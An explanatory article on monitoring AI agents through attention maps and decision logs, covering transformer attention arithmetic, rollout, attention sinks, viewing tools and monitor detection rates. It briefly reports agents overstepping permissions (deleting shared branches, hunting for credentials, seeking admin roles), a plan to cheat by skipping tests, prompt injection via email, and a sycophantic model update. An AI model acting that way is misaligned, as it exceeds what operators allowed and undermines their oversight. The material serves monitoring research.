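# Attention maps and decision logs as tools for monitoring AI behaviour

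## What engineers can observe when an AI system acts

Engineers use attention maps and decision logs to monitor AI systems. An attention map is a grid of numbers from inside a language model that shows how strongly one component draws on each piece of the text so far. The software around the model writes the decision log, a time-ordered record of what the system received, what it did and what followed. Engineers consult these records when a system has done something unexpected, and some also have other programs read them while the system is running.

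### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The invoice is due on", the tokens "Monday", "Friday" and "the" might share most of the probability, while "banana" would get almost none. Software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 300 tokens takes 300 steps. Because of the random draw, the same prompt can produce different answers.

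The model passes its input through a stack of layers to compute the probabilities. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of a layer. A feedforward block processes each position in the text separately. An attention block moves information between positions, using several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a weight for every token up to that point, gathers information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the current token's numbers.

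For example, after "A report about the Impressionists", a model should continue with "has", not "have", because the subject, "report", is singular. But the current token, "Impressionists", is plural. One or more attention heads must bring forward the information that "report" is singular, since no other part of the model moves information between positions. An engineer looking at such a head's attention map would hope to find a large number where "Impressionists" meets "report".

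The word "weight" has two meanings here. The model computes attention weights afresh for each text. The model's own weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that were set in training and stay the same for every text. "Access to a model's weights" means access to these fixed numbers, which lets engineers run the model on their own machines and inspect every step of the computation.

### From text to tool calls

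A language model on its own only outputs text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions. There is no agreed definition of the word, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Simon Willison, who writes a blog on software, adds the loop and a goal to the definition. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) also requires that the system plan for itself, which excludes programs that only complete a line of code.

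A user gives the agent a task, such as finding out why a software test fails. The model produces text that includes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, query a service or change a file. Ordinary software, which engineers call scaffolding, extracts the request, may check it against a list of permissions, and carries it out. The scaffolding then appends the result, such as an error message, to the text and runs the model again. The next tool call might open the file named in the error message. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or a limit stops it. The earlier steps stay in the text and serve as the agent's short-term memory.

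In this arrangement, the model has no direct access to files or network connections. All its inputs and requests pass through the scaffolding, so that is the natural place to log them.

A transcript is the full text of one run, including the prompts, the tool calls, their results and any reasoning the model wrote. OpenAI's developer guide *Trace grading* calls this a "trace". A transcript can be wrong about the world. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked". An engineer has to check the booking database to find out whether the reservation exists.

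Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before an answer or action. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, cite a test of an OpenAI agent in which a plan to cheat by skipping the software tests appeared in the chain of thought. They also warn that such text is not always faithful, meaning it does not always reflect what caused the output.

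### What counts as an unexpected action

An AI agent's action is unexpected if it falls outside the agent's task, its permissions or the intent of its operator, the person or organisation that set it to work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its programming agent. A user asked one agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old working copies of a project's code, and it issued a command to delete copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent met a login error and started searching the machine for other credentials. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a third agent, which was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account.

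Anthropic's engineers distinguish four reasons for such actions. The agent may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal but taking steps the user would not approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. Someone may have planted instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads (prompt injection). Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own.

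Engineers can rarely tell from the command alone whether an action was unexpected, since the same deletion is routine if the user asked for it. Anthropic encountered this problem with auto mode, a setting of Claude Code in which an automatic classifier approves or blocks tool calls in place of the user. In most of the wrongly approved calls that the company examined, the classifier had correctly identified the command as dangerous but treated something the user had said earlier as consent. A monitor therefore needs the user's request as well as the action.

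### Three questions and two records

Engineers investigating an unexpected action want to know what happened, what influenced it, and whether it will happen again, and each question requires different evidence. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant, where hidden instructions in an email could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. Public advisories describe what happened but don't explain what influenced it. The model may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from the user's own, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning text. To judge whether the fault could recur after Microsoft's repair, they would also want documentation of the assistant's defences and of what the repair changed.

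Ezell and colleagues divide the influences on an AI system's behaviour into system factors, such as training data and scaffolding; contextual factors, such as a misleading web page or a broken tool; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking a relevant input. They stress that the term "cognitive errors" does not imply a human-like mind. Some causes arise long before the conversation in which the behaviour appears. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it later wrote that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the problem in combination. A record of one conversation with that model would contain the flattery but not the training changes.

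An attention map shows which tokens a given head drew on at a given step, which is a narrow part of what influences the output. Researchers have long disputed how much this explains about the output. To obtain the map, an engineer needs the model's weights or a developer willing to provide that kind of access. Many of the most capable models are closed, so customers send text to the developer's service and receive text back without seeing the computation.

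A decision log is the main evidence for what happened. It also helps engineers work out what influenced an action, because it preserves the model's input at the time. Any organisation that runs an agent can keep one, whether the model is open or closed, because the scaffolding produces the log.

With closed models, attention maps and full decision logs are often available only to different parties. Anthropic can inspect the internals of its own models, but it acknowledges that when customers build agents on its service, it cannot reliably link their separate requests into sessions. The customer can log the whole run but cannot produce an attention map for any step. Claude Code is an exception because Anthropic supplies both the model and the surrounding software.

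Neither an attention map nor a decision log is enough to tell whether a behaviour will recur. To test this, an engineer has to run the system again under the same conditions, preferably many times, because tokens are sampled randomly and a single run without the behaviour is weak evidence that it won't recur.

### How to measure a monitor

A monitor is a person, rule or model that reads a record and raises an alarm. Most automatic monitors produce a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which it triggers an alarm. Suppose a monitor scores ten agent runs from 0 to 100. Five runs contain an unexpected action and score 95, 85, 70, 55 and 30. The other five are harmless and score 75, 40, 25, 15 and 5.

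The detection rate is the share of bad cases that set off an alarm. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Both depend on the threshold:

| Alarm above | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 20 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve, or ROC-AUC, summarises it in one number. According to Google's *Classification*, a tutorial for developers, this area equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one. The ten runs form 25 pairs of one bad and one harmless run. The bad runs that scored 95 and 85 each outscore all five harmless runs, those that scored 70 and 55 outscore four each, and the one that scored 30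 outscores three. The bad run therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives a ROC-AUC of 84%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect monitor would give 100%.

ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing two monitors, but Google recommends using it this way only when the data are roughly balanced between good and bad cases. Logs from real agents are far from balanced. Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. A fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding a slower check of everything the filter flagged cut the false positive rate to 0.4% but raised the share of missed cases to 17%. With only 52 cases, that 17% is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

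Even a 0.4% false-alarm rate means 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls. If ten of the 10,000 calls were dangerous, the classifier would catch about eight, and five out of six alarms would be false.

### Watching live, reviewing and investigating

Live monitoring happens while the agent is working and somebody can still stop it. Review happens soon after a run, to check whether the result is acceptable. An investigation starts from a known incident and works backwards.

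The 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 did little live monitoring of AI agents. The sample was small, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. Live monitoring could mean watching the action log, reading the reasoning text, or pausing the agent. Most participants never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning, and the others skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that close watching seemed unnecessary because the developers usually gave agents small, quick tasks. The developers discussed review more than any other form of oversight, and some read every line of code an agent had written.

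In Anthropic's usage data, people with about ten sessions of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 5% of turns. More experienced users did so in about 9%, although they also more often let it run without approving each action. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring. That may be too generous, since an interruption shows only that the user was present. In 17% of interruptions, users stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, which they could notice without reading a log.

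People tire of checking each action. Anthropic placed one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests of 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. The gap is still large enough to suggest that software will do most of the live checking.

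An investigation comes too late to prevent the harm, but it can be far more thorough. Ezell and colleagues note that investigators may need the same model version, settings and scaffolding to reconstruct an incident, and in severe cases may also need access to the model's internals, which attention maps require too. They recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs by default, because nobody knows during a run whether an investigator will later need its log.

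## How an attention map is computed and what its numbers mean

An engineer with a model's weights can obtain the attention maps for a logged text by running it through the model again. Each head's map has one row and one column per token, and a token's row gives the share of attention that the head assigns to that token and to each earlier one. The arithmetic behind these shares is short and explains many of the ways people misread a map.

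### From scores to weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. Its attention heads compute:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The head multiplies each token's vector (a list of numbers) by three matrices, fixed after training, to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, and the key like a label it can match. The value is the content the head passes on. Q, K and V are matrices containing the queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the number of entries in a query or key.

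Suppose a head with d = 4 is processing the three-token text "The invoice is", and the current token is "is". That token's query is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) for "The", (1, 0, 1, 0) for "invoice" and (1, −1, 0, 0) for "is". The head computes the dot product of the query with each key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results, which gives 4, 2 and 0. Dividing these by √4 = 2 gives scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0.

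The division keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues used d = 64, so without the division typical scores would have been about 8 in magnitude. They suspected that training would make almost no progress if softmax were applied to scores this large.

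Softmax turns the scores into shares. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11. The attention weights are therefore 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A language model must also ignore later tokens, because in training it learns to predict each next token without seeing it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write this rule as a mask that the head adds to the scaled scores before softmax. The mask is 0 for the current and earlier positions and minus infinity for later ones. Since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, later tokens get no weight. If "invoice" has scores of 1 for "The" and 0 for itself, the complete map is:

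| Current token | "The" | "invoice" | "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| "invoice" | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |
| "is" | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The weights in each row add up to 1 and depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. Three scores of −3 give each token a weight of one third, even though none of the keys matched the query well. A large weight may therefore mean only that the other tokens scored even lower.

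### From weights to effects

The head multiplies each token's value vector by that token's weight and adds the results to produce its output. The model then applies another fixed matrix, the output projection, which turns the outputs of all the heads in the layer into a single vector of the original size. The model adds this vector to the current token's numbers. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, eight heads each produced 64 numbers, and the projection mapped these 512 numbers to another 512.

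Ferrando and colleagues use a rearrangement that gives each head its own slice of the output projection. This separates the query and key matrices, which determine where the head reads, from the value and output matrices, which determine what it writes. An attention map shows only where the head reads.

This omission can reverse the ranking of the tokens. Suppose that, in the example, the value vectors have these lengths after the output projection:

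| Token | Attention weight | Length of projected value | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "invoice" | 0.24 | 2 | 0.49 |
| "is" | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

"The" receives two thirds of the attention and contributes least. "Invoice" contributes about seven times as much with a third of the weight.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed the quantity in the last column as a better measure. The quantity is ‖αf(x)‖, where α is the attention weight, f(x) is the token's vector after the value and output matrices, and the double bars mean length, or norm. An engineer who can extract attention weights can also compute this quantity, since the only other inputs are the token vectors and the model's fixed matrices.

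Kobayashi and colleagues applied their norm-based measure to BERT, an early language model from Google, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that many of BERT's heads give very large weights to the separator token, which marks the boundary between passages. The new measure showed that this token contributed little. Its projected vector tended to be short where its weight was large, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between length and weight, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also contributed less, but through shorter vectors rather than smaller weights, so a map of weights cannot show this effect.

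The correction matters more in some heads than in others. Projected vectors in BERT typically varied by about 22% around their average length, but in the head with the widest spread, the longest was 13 times as long as the shortest. The correction ignores direction, so two long vectors each have a large norm even if they point in opposite directions and cancel when the head adds them. Ferrando and colleagues describe an alternative that accounts for direction by measuring how close each token's weighted vector is to the head's final output.

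### Following information through the layers

In the first layer, the column for "invoice" refers to the word itself. In deeper layers, it refers only to the position where the word stood. By then, earlier layers have added information from other tokens to that position, so a large weight on it in layer 20 may reflect that added information.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), Abnar and Zuidema observed the consequences in a six-layer model they trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in the sentence about the Impressionists. The first layers had distinct attention patterns, but above the third layer the weights were almost uniform, even when the model answered correctly. Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods for tracing attention back to the original tokens, attention rollout and attention flow.

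Both methods first account for the fact that a layer adds its output to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them. Abnar and Zuidema assume that half of the content at each position stays in place and half comes through attention. If A is the attention map, usually averaged over the layer's heads, the adjusted map is Â = (A + I)/2, where I is the grid with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Rollout then multiplies the adjusted maps of all the layers, which for two layers gives R = Â₂Â₁.

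Consider the text "The invoice". "The" can give weight only to itself. Suppose "invoice" gives "The" a weight of 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.4 in layer 2:

| Row for "invoice" | Raw weights ("The", "invoice") | Adjusted weights ("The", "invoice") |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Layer 2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 |

Information from "The" can reach the "invoice" position by two routes. It can stay at its position in layer 1 and move to "invoice" in layer 2, which contributes 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. It can also move to "invoice" in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which contributes 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Rollout adds these contributions and attributes 0.52 of the final "invoice" position to "The", compared with a raw weight of 0.4 in the last layer. The remaining 0.48 goes to "invoice".

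Attention flow treats the same network as a set of pipes, with the adjusted weights as their capacities, and computes the largest amount that could travel from one end to the other. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the two routes from "The" can carry 0.2 and 0.4, so its flow is 0.6. The flow from "invoice" is also 0.6. The flows don't add up to 1, because each original token's flow is calculated separately.

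To test the methods, Abnar and Zuidema replaced one input token at a time with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The raw weights of the last layer had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage almost disappeared on DistilBERT, a larger pretrained model that they tested on classifying the sentiment of sentences. There, the correlations with a different, gradient-based measure of importance were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

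Neither of these models had the mask that hides later tokens. With a mask, both methods favour the start of the text, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. The first token's row is always 1 followed by zeros, so any share rollout assigns to that token in one layer stays with it in the next. If ten layers all had the weights of layer 2 in the example, rollout would attribute 89% of "invoice" to "The", although no layer gave it more than 0.4. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to before using either method on such a model.

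*AtMan* (2023) reports a test of rollout on a model that generates text. On a reading-comprehension dataset, rollout identified the relevant parts of the input with a mean average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the method *AtMan* proposes, which perturbs the attention. On images, rollout gave spuriously high values to the last two patches. The comparison may be biased because it comes from the paper proposing the better-scoring method, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

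Rollout also produces the same map whichever output an engineer wants to explain, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers. If a language model assigns 40% to "Monday" and 35% to "Friday", both words have the same rollout map. Rollout leaves out the value vectors and the feedforward blocks, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for propagation within the rollout calculation, not for what happens to the model's actual vectors.

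Flow is rarely practical for a large language model. Abnar and Zuidema give the computation required as d × n² for rollout and d² × n⁴ for flow, where d is the number of layers and n is the number of tokens. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by 16 for flow.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, the first column of an attention map stands out most. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80% of all attention in Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, goes to the first token of a typical prompt. This token is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Researchers call a token an attention sink if it attracts much attention but contributes little to the output.

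Some researchers called this pattern "null attention" in 2019. Xiao, Tian and colleagues gave it its present name, the "attention sink", in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted to run chatbots on very long conversations, and to save memory they stored keys and values for only the 1,024 most recent tokens. Llama-2-13B's predictions became far worse once the first tokens dropped out. Its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose to 5,158. When the researchers kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks raised it only to 5.60, so the tokens' position mattered far more than their meaning.

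Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to softmax. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant, so the surplus weight has to go somewhere. The first token is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token attends only to itself, so attention never brings it information from the rest of the text.

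A sink works best if its value vector is short, and measurements show that it usually is. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's key and value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token still received high scores because its key pointed in nearly the same direction as the queries, and a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as their lengths. In the worked example, "The" likewise has a weight of 0.67 but hardly any effect.

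Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, that gives nearly all its weight to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, it gives the weight to the first token, which has the shortest value vector. The sink therefore keeps the head's output small when the previous token isn't an apostrophe.

Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models need sinks to prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends the tokens' vectors, so after many layers the vectors in a long text could become almost indistinguishable. Heads that put their weight on a sink do little blending. The researchers changed one word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much more widely through the other tokens' vectors when they had removed the opening marker. They also trained small models on equal amounts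 of text but with different limits on how many tokens a model saw at a time. Models limited to 128 tokens developed almost no sinks, and sinks became much more common as the limit rose.

The training experiment is better evidence than the test on Gemma 7B, because removing the opening marker from a model that has always had one may break the model. In one of the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained, removing the marker raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. Some of the extra spreading in Gemma 7B may therefore have occurred because the model was no longer working properly.

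Sun and colleagues traced how sinks form in the Llama and Qwen families. An early feedforward block adds extremely large numbers at a few places in the vectors of a few tokens, often including the first. Before the next block, the model rescales every vector to a standard length, which shrinks everything except the large numbers towards zero in the affected vectors. These tokens therefore end up with nearly the same vector in every text, and heads can learn to match it. Sun and colleagues still found sinks after changing the rescaling step to remove the large numbers, so the large numbers can help produce sinks but aren't required.

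They also suppressed sinks without making the model worse at predicting text, which counts against the idea that every capable model needs them. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that models with ordinary softmax attention do need sinks for tasks where they must respond to a trigger. Both results can hold if a modified model has another way to switch a head off.

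Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest makes the remaining pattern easier to see. This is safe only if the sink carries no information. Some researchers regard the sink as an empty position, but according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), others see it as a staging area where the model stores information for later use. An engineer can check the norm of the sink's contribution in the relevant head before discarding the column.

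Similar artefacts occur in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that these models concentrate attention on background patches with little information. An attention map laid over a photograph can therefore highlight a blank wall. Researchers responded to unusually long vectors in vision transformers by adding "register tokens", which correspond to no part of the image (*BOS Summary*, 2026). Models that handle both images and text can have sinks on the opening text marker and on uninformative patches at the same time.

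### Architectures that reduce sinks

Some recent models can switch a head off directly. In gated attention, the model multiplies the head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token. A gate near 0 removes almost all of the head's output, whatever its attention weights are. Su and colleagues describe a comparison of more than 30 variants, in which a gate cut the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 models use gated attention.

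Other researchers have changed softmax itself. One version, Softmax-1, adds 1 to the sum that softmax divides by, so the weights can total less than 1. With three scores of −3, each token gets a weight of about 0.04 instead of 0.33, and the weights total only about 0.13. Su and colleagues report that this change reduced the first token's share of attention from 65% to 3.3% in one set of experiments. Xiao and colleagues tried the same formula in 2023, but their small test model still relied on several initial tokens. A variant called Softpick eliminated sinks completely, but the evidence comes from models with only 340 million parameters. Both gates and altered softmax functions generally require training a model from scratch, so they don't help with models already in use.

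These designs make maps cleaner but change how engineers must read them. In a gated model, a head can have a sharp, plausible map and still contribute nothing because its gate is closed, so the record should include the gate values too. With Softmax-1, a row's total becomes informative because a low total means that no token scored highly for that head.

Hybrid models go further and replace most attention layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* examines a design in which three of every four layers compress the earlier text into a fixed-size summary. These layers compute no softmax map over earlier tokens, so an engineer would get ordinary maps for only a quarter of the layers. Abandoning softmax attention may not eliminate sinks either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) computed a comparable measure for Mamba, a model family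 without attention heads, and found that the first token increasingly dominated in deeper layers. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes sinks that move from step to step and often fall on blank spaces, so deleting the first column would not remove them.

### The size of the record

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so it produces 1,024 attention maps for every text. The 405B version has 126 layers with 128 heads each and produces 16,128.

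Each map grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a grid of a million cells, about half of which the mask sets to zero. Without those zeros, the smaller model would still yield about 512 million weights, or about one gigabyte at two bytes per weight. An agent's transcript can be far longer, and at 100,000 tokens the same model would yield about five trillion weights, or ten terabytes.

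A live monitor could process only the newest row of each map, since earlier rows don't change as the text grows. After 1,000 tokens, that is still about a million weights for every new token. Averaging all the heads into one map reduces the amount of data by a factor of 1,024, but it hides heads with specialised roles, and in a model with strong sinks, most of the averaged weight falls in the first column.

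## Tools for viewing attention heads and what they have shown

Every text yields so many attention maps that software for viewing them has to help the engineer choose which ones to examine. The oldest tools display the maps for one short text. Newer ones condense long texts, trace a prediction back through the layers, or collect one head's behaviour across a dataset.

### Viewing one text

BertViz is a free tool that runs in a notebook, a document that combines code with its results. An engineer loads an open model, sets it to return its attention weights, and passes the weights and tokens to BertViz. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) describes the tool's three views.

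The head view shows the text in two columns, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. A thicker line means a larger weight, and each head has its own colour. The engineer chooses a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to see only its lines. The model view shows a thumbnail of every map in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, and clicking on a thumbnail enlarges it. The neuron view shows how one token's weights are calculated, with its query, the keys, the entry-by-entry products of the query and each key, the dot products and the weights after softmax.

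Vig tried the tool on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. One head put most of its weight on the previous word, and others picked out list items, verbs or acronyms. He also looked for gender bias. Given "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model continued as if "She" meant the nurse, but when "He" replaced "She", the continuation implied the doctor. In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor". That head is a plausible source of the bias, but Vig did not alter it to see whether the continuation would change.

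The neuron view can show why an attention pattern arises. Vig examined a head whose attention weights declined with distance from the current token. Its queries were almost identical for every token except the first, so the weights seemed not to depend on the content of the text. A few entries in the vectors produced most of the decline.

According to its documentation, *BertViz* is designed for shorter inputs and may run slowly on long texts or large models. Its neuron view works only with modified versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, all old models. BertViz is therefore most useful to an engineer who can reproduce a problem in a few sentences.

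### Condensing a long text

SAVIS replaces the grid of tokens with a grid of sentences. *A Sentence-Level Visualization of Attention in Large Language Models* (Seo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a Wikipedia article with 2,233 tokens in 50 sentences. Its token grid has about five million cells, and its sentence grid has 2,500. Each dot in the sentence grid stands for a pair of sentences, with a stronger colour for a higher score. Hovering over a dot displays both sentences, and the engineer can then open the token-level weights between them.

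The score for two sentences is the largest weight that any head in any layer gives from a token in one sentence to a token in the other. Seo and colleagues chose the maximum because an average would dilute the signal from a specialised head. However, this means a single head can determine the score. If one head gives a comma a weight of 0.9 and a thousand other heads give the sentence almost nothing, the score is still 0.9. Long sentences also have more chances of a high score because they have more token pairs, and a sentence that contains an attention sink can score highly with every sentence after it.

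Seo and colleagues worked with public relations practitioners who used Gemma 7B to rate texts for attitudes such as trust and satisfaction. On 100 public comments about a US environmental law, the model's ratings were initially 77.5% accurate. One comment opened with strong support for the law, but the model rated its trust as 0. SAVIS gave that opening sentence a score of only 0.06 when the model produced the rating. The practitioners changed the prompt so that the model reasoned before rating, and accuracy rose to 94%. On 230 Amazon reviews, they found that the model misread conditional statements such as "I would have given 5 stars if...". Rewording the prompt raised accuracy from 82.5% to about 90%.

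Seo and colleagues also compared SAVIS with BertViz, with an older attention viewer called Dodrio, and with no visualisation at all. Twenty participants spent 60 minutes on each dataset, looking for errors and revising the prompt. The average results for the environmental comments were:

| | SAVIS | BertViz | SAVIS and BertViz | Dodrio | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors identified | 7.2 | 5.3 | 8.8 | 6.9 | 1.5 |
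| Minutes to identify an error | 7.9 | 11.5 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 46.3 |
| Prompt revisions | 2.3 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Final accuracy | 88.5% | 86.3% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 83.1% |

The differences in accuracy were smaller on the Amazon reviews, where participants reached 85.0% with SAVIS, 87.7% with SAVIS and BertViz together, and 83.1% with no tool.

This is a small study by the developers of the winning tool. It measured whether people improved a prompt, not whether the map had identified the cause of an error. Asking a model to reason first is a standard technique that might have helped the practitioners without any map. Even so, participants with no tool revised their prompts most often but improved them least, which suggests the visualisations helped people decide what to revise.

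### Tracing one prediction through the model

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool built by researchers at Meta that draws a graph from a predicted token back to the input. The tool works down from the top layer and at each step keeps only the connections whose contribution exceeds a threshold the engineer can set. Clicking on a connection shows the head most responsible for it.

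For the selected head, the tool shows the attention map beside a contribution map, which estimates how much each token affected the output of the attention block. The contributions add up to the head's importance at that step instead of to 1, so a head that sends all its weight to a sink has an almost empty contribution map.

The graph also covers the feedforward blocks, which attention maps don't show. Tufanov and colleagues gave Meta's small model OPT-125m a sentence about a war that began in 1732 and asked it to complete the year the war ended. A feedforward block in layer 10 promoted numbers greater than 32, so the predicted end came after the beginning.

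The tool identified the important connections about 100 times faster than methods that alter one component at a time and rerun the model. It supported GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2, and its developers tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters. These model families are now old, but the design is still a useful reference because it displays weights and contributions together. It covers only one prediction at a time, so an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a head was behaving unusually.

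### Following one head across a dataset

An engineer has to see a head on many texts to know what is usual for it. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots queries and keys together to show attention trends in BERT, GPT-2 and a vision transformer. Anthropic's HeadVis goes further by combining a head's patterns across a dataset with an analysis of the features behind each attention score. Luger, Kamath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on heads from Claude Haiku 3.5 in *HeadVis* (2026).

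The engineer begins with a scatter plot in which each point is a head and each axis is a metric the engineer chooses. One metric is the induction score, which is the average weight a head gives to "B" when the current token is "A" and "A B" occurred earlier. An induction head attends to "B" in this way, which helps the model continue a repeated sequence. Other metrics include the weight on the previous token and the entropy, which measures how evenly a head spreads its weight. Heads at the extremes of a metric often do something recognisable.

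After selecting a head, the engineer browses texts from the dataset. HeadVis groups the texts by the largest attention weight they contain and colours each token by its own largest weight. Hovering over a token shows where it attends. Anthropic's released code, *headvis*, divides the texts into ten bands, so the engineer can also check examples where the head was less active. It ignores the first row and column of the attention matrix when computing the maximum, which should keep an attention sink on the first token from filling the top band.

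The next view in HeadVis plots the queries, keys and outputs of the token pairs for which the head produced the largest outputs. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way to show long vectors in a few dimensions. Separate clusters suggest that the head has separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues use these plots to generate hypotheses, not to test them. Two clusters can look distinct even if the difference between them doesn't affect the attention score, and a real distinction can lie in dimensions that the plot leaves out. To check a hypothesis, the engineer attributes individual attention scores to features.

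The released code is an unmaintained reference version, and engineers must write the parts that connect it to their own model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, has done this for many of them. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced views of more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis* panel lists the top heads by induction score, previous-token score, entropy or self-attention.

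Lin and Chanin used the induction score to search the 192 heads of Qwen 3.5 0.8B. They found one that, each time the species name "Glenea anticepunctata" is repeated, attends to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. Qwen 3.5 uses gated attention, so an engineer would need this head's gate values as well as its attention map.

### Attributing an attention score to features

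An attention map gives one number for a pair of tokens but doesn't show what produced it. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) describe a method, QK attribution, for breaking down the score behind this number. They acknowledge that other researchers used the same strategy earlier, though in less depth.

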